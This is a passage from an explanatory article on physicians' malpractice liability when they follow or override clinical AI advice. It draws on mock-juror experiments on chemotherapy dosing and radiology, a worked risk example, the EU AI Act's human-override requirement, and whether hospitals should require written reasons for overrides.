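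| Declined | If the patient is injured, the patient's lawyer can point to a correct warning | The physician may have prevented an injury, and usually nobody finds out |

Physicians therefore seldom get credit for a good override, while a bad one leaves a timestamped record. Following the software isn't a complete defence either. *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* notes that a physician who followed a recommendation may still be liable if they failed to use clinical judgement or if the advice departed from accepted care.

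Courts are supposed to judge a decision by what the physician could have known at the time. An anaesthetist who silenced an alarm because a colleague was drawing blood from the arterial line may have acted reasonably even if the pressure really fell a minute later. Jurors, however, already know about the injury when they hear about the decision.

The patient also has to prove causation, which could be difficult with blood pressure alerts. A patient with kidney injury would have to show that treatment when the alarm sounded would probably have prevented the injury, and the trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index have not shown that such treatment protects the kidneys. This weak evidence, which makes anaesthetists hesitate to follow the alarm, would also help them defend a decision to ignore it.

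### What mock jurors thought of drug doses

Legal scholars had warned that physicians would risk liability by following AI advice that departed from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or five times that dose, and her physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient always came to harm, and participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision.

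Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. Higher ratings mean less blame.

| AI advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
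| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints one of the German physicians' means as 60.07, but its other figures imply about 6.1.)

The physician who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose got the lowest rating in every group. That physician had departed from both the AI's advice and usual practice, so the low rating alone doesn't show how much each mattered. Averaging across the rows separates the two effects. In 2020, following the AI raised the rating by 1.2 points and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.7. In the 2023 American sample, the gains were 0.4 and 0.3.

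The penalty for declining advice looks much smaller in the later sample. People may have become more familiar with AI's mistakes, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. In 2020, 693 people failed the comprehension checks, and the remaining groups were uneven, with 401 people in one and 284 in another. Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern when they included those who had failed.

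Americans in 2020 rated a physician who accepted AI advice to give a fivefold dose slightly higher than one who rejected it in favour of standard care. The later samples rated the two decisions about equally, so rejecting the unusual advice gave the physician no clear advantage in these ratings. Tobia and colleagues expect the incentive to follow AI to grow as its use becomes more common, because people's idea of what is reasonable depends partly on what is usual.

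The German physicians, who came from four university hospitals, generally gave higher ratings than the public did. They knew they were judging a colleague, so the higher ratings may reflect sympathy. They may equally reflect a better understanding of how uncertain treatment is.

### When the software saw the bleed

Experiments in radiology found a larger penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public considered two malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

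Participants were more lenient toward radiologists after learning that the AI makes mistakes. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein says that knowing about AI's errors also increases sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. Physicians therefore have a legal as well as a clinical reason to want vendors to publish error rates.

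The team then varied when the radiologist read the scan in the brain bleed case. In one version, the radiologist read it once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. Among 282 mock jurors, nearly 75% of those who read about the single reading found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those who read about two readings. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports the result, which appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026.

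So jurors seem to excuse a wrong override more readily when the physician has visibly taken care over it. But practices must weigh lower liability against longer reading times, Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a health care news outlet. A separate AJMC article noted that no one knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

None of these experiments involved anaesthesia or pain care. A preoperative clinic could easily copy the double reading by having the anaesthetist record a risk estimate before opening the software's. In theatre, the anaesthetist has no time to do this. A jury might make allowances for the lack of time, or might consider only that an alarm sounded and nobody treated the patient.

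In pain care, the penalty for overriding would probably push prescribers towards refusing opioids. If a patient dies of an overdose after the physician overrode a high risk score, the family's lawyer can use the score as evidence, while a patient who spends a year in pain after losing a prescription has much less evidence to show a jury. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, similarly says that in his field, fear of disagreeing with AI leads to extra scans and tests for patients who don't need them.

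The experiments also leave out most of a real trial, including expert witnesses, cross-examination and discussion among jurors. Most claims settle before trial, although the lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. Every case in these studies began with an injured patient, which makes overriding the AI look riskier than it is.

Suppose an anaesthetist believes that following a recommendation carries a 10% chance of injuring the patient, and declining it a 2% chance. Suppose also that every injured patient sues, and wins 30% of the time if the physician followed the advice and 50% of the time if the physician declined it. The anaesthetist would then have a 3% chance of losing a case by following the advice and a 1% chance by declining. Declining would carry the greater legal risk only if it reduced the chance of injury by less than 40%, which here means to a figure above 6%. The added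 legal risk of declining therefore matters most when the physician only slightly prefers to decline. When the advice is plainly dangerous, declining is safer for both the patient and the physician.

### The power to override in European law

The European Union's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires a company that supplies a high-risk AI system to enable the people overseeing it "to disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation. These people must also be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system safely. The Act requires all of this only "as appropriate and proportionate".

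These rules don't yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the new date for AI in medical devices at 2 August 2028. The rules will cover systems on the market by then only if their makers significantly change the design afterwards, though a separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. A hospital could therefore buy a blood pressure alarm in 2027 and use it for years outside the Act. The amending law also allows the European Commission to limit particular requirements where existing product law protects people equally well.

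Article 14 requires companies to make overriding possible, but it does not protect a physician whose override harms a patient or limit how much explanation a hospital can demand. A system with a prominent "reject" button could comply even if physicians had to fill in a two-page form each time they used it.

In the United States, state law mostly governs malpractice. The AMA voted in November 2026 to seek legal protection for physicians who decline AI advice, which suggests that physicians can't generally count on such protection now.

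### Whether some friction is worth keeping

Modi wants hospitals to let clinicians override AI without unnecessary paperwork. One argument for keeping some paperwork is that a physician who has to give a reason may notice that there isn't a good one. But requiring a reason can also deter good overrides. If it prevents eight careless overrides and two sound ones, patients probably gain, but they lose if the numbers are reversed.

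The closest evidence in pain care comes from the primary care trial described earlier. Clinicians who had to justify an opioid order prescribed slightly less than the control group. Those who saw how they compared with colleagues prescribed even less, and they didn't have to type anything during the visit. Feedback after the visit may therefore reduce prescribing more than requiring a justification during it. The trial doesn't show whether the prescriptions that clinicians abandoned were careless, or what happened to those patients' pain.

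A written reason can also protect the physician. A note such as "Sensor 15 cm too high, true pressure 72" shows that the anaesthetist checked the reading, and the double-reading experiment suggests that jurors give credit for checking. Selecting the first reason on a menu would probably offer little protection, and might look worse than giving no reason if the selected one was plainly untrue.

At present, almost all the effort falls on physicians who disagree with the AI's advice. A hospital could even this out by occasionally asking physicians for a reason when they accept the advice, which would slightly reduce the temptation to agree just to avoid the effort.

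It would also make sense to require reasons only where overrides are usually mistaken. Warnings about drugs and doses for patients with poor kidney function are good candidates and worth a few seconds of typing, since reviewers in Nanji's hospital study found almost none of those overrides appropriate. For opioid allergy warnings, a compulsory reason would mainly make prescribers explain repeatedly that morphine once made the patient feel sick.
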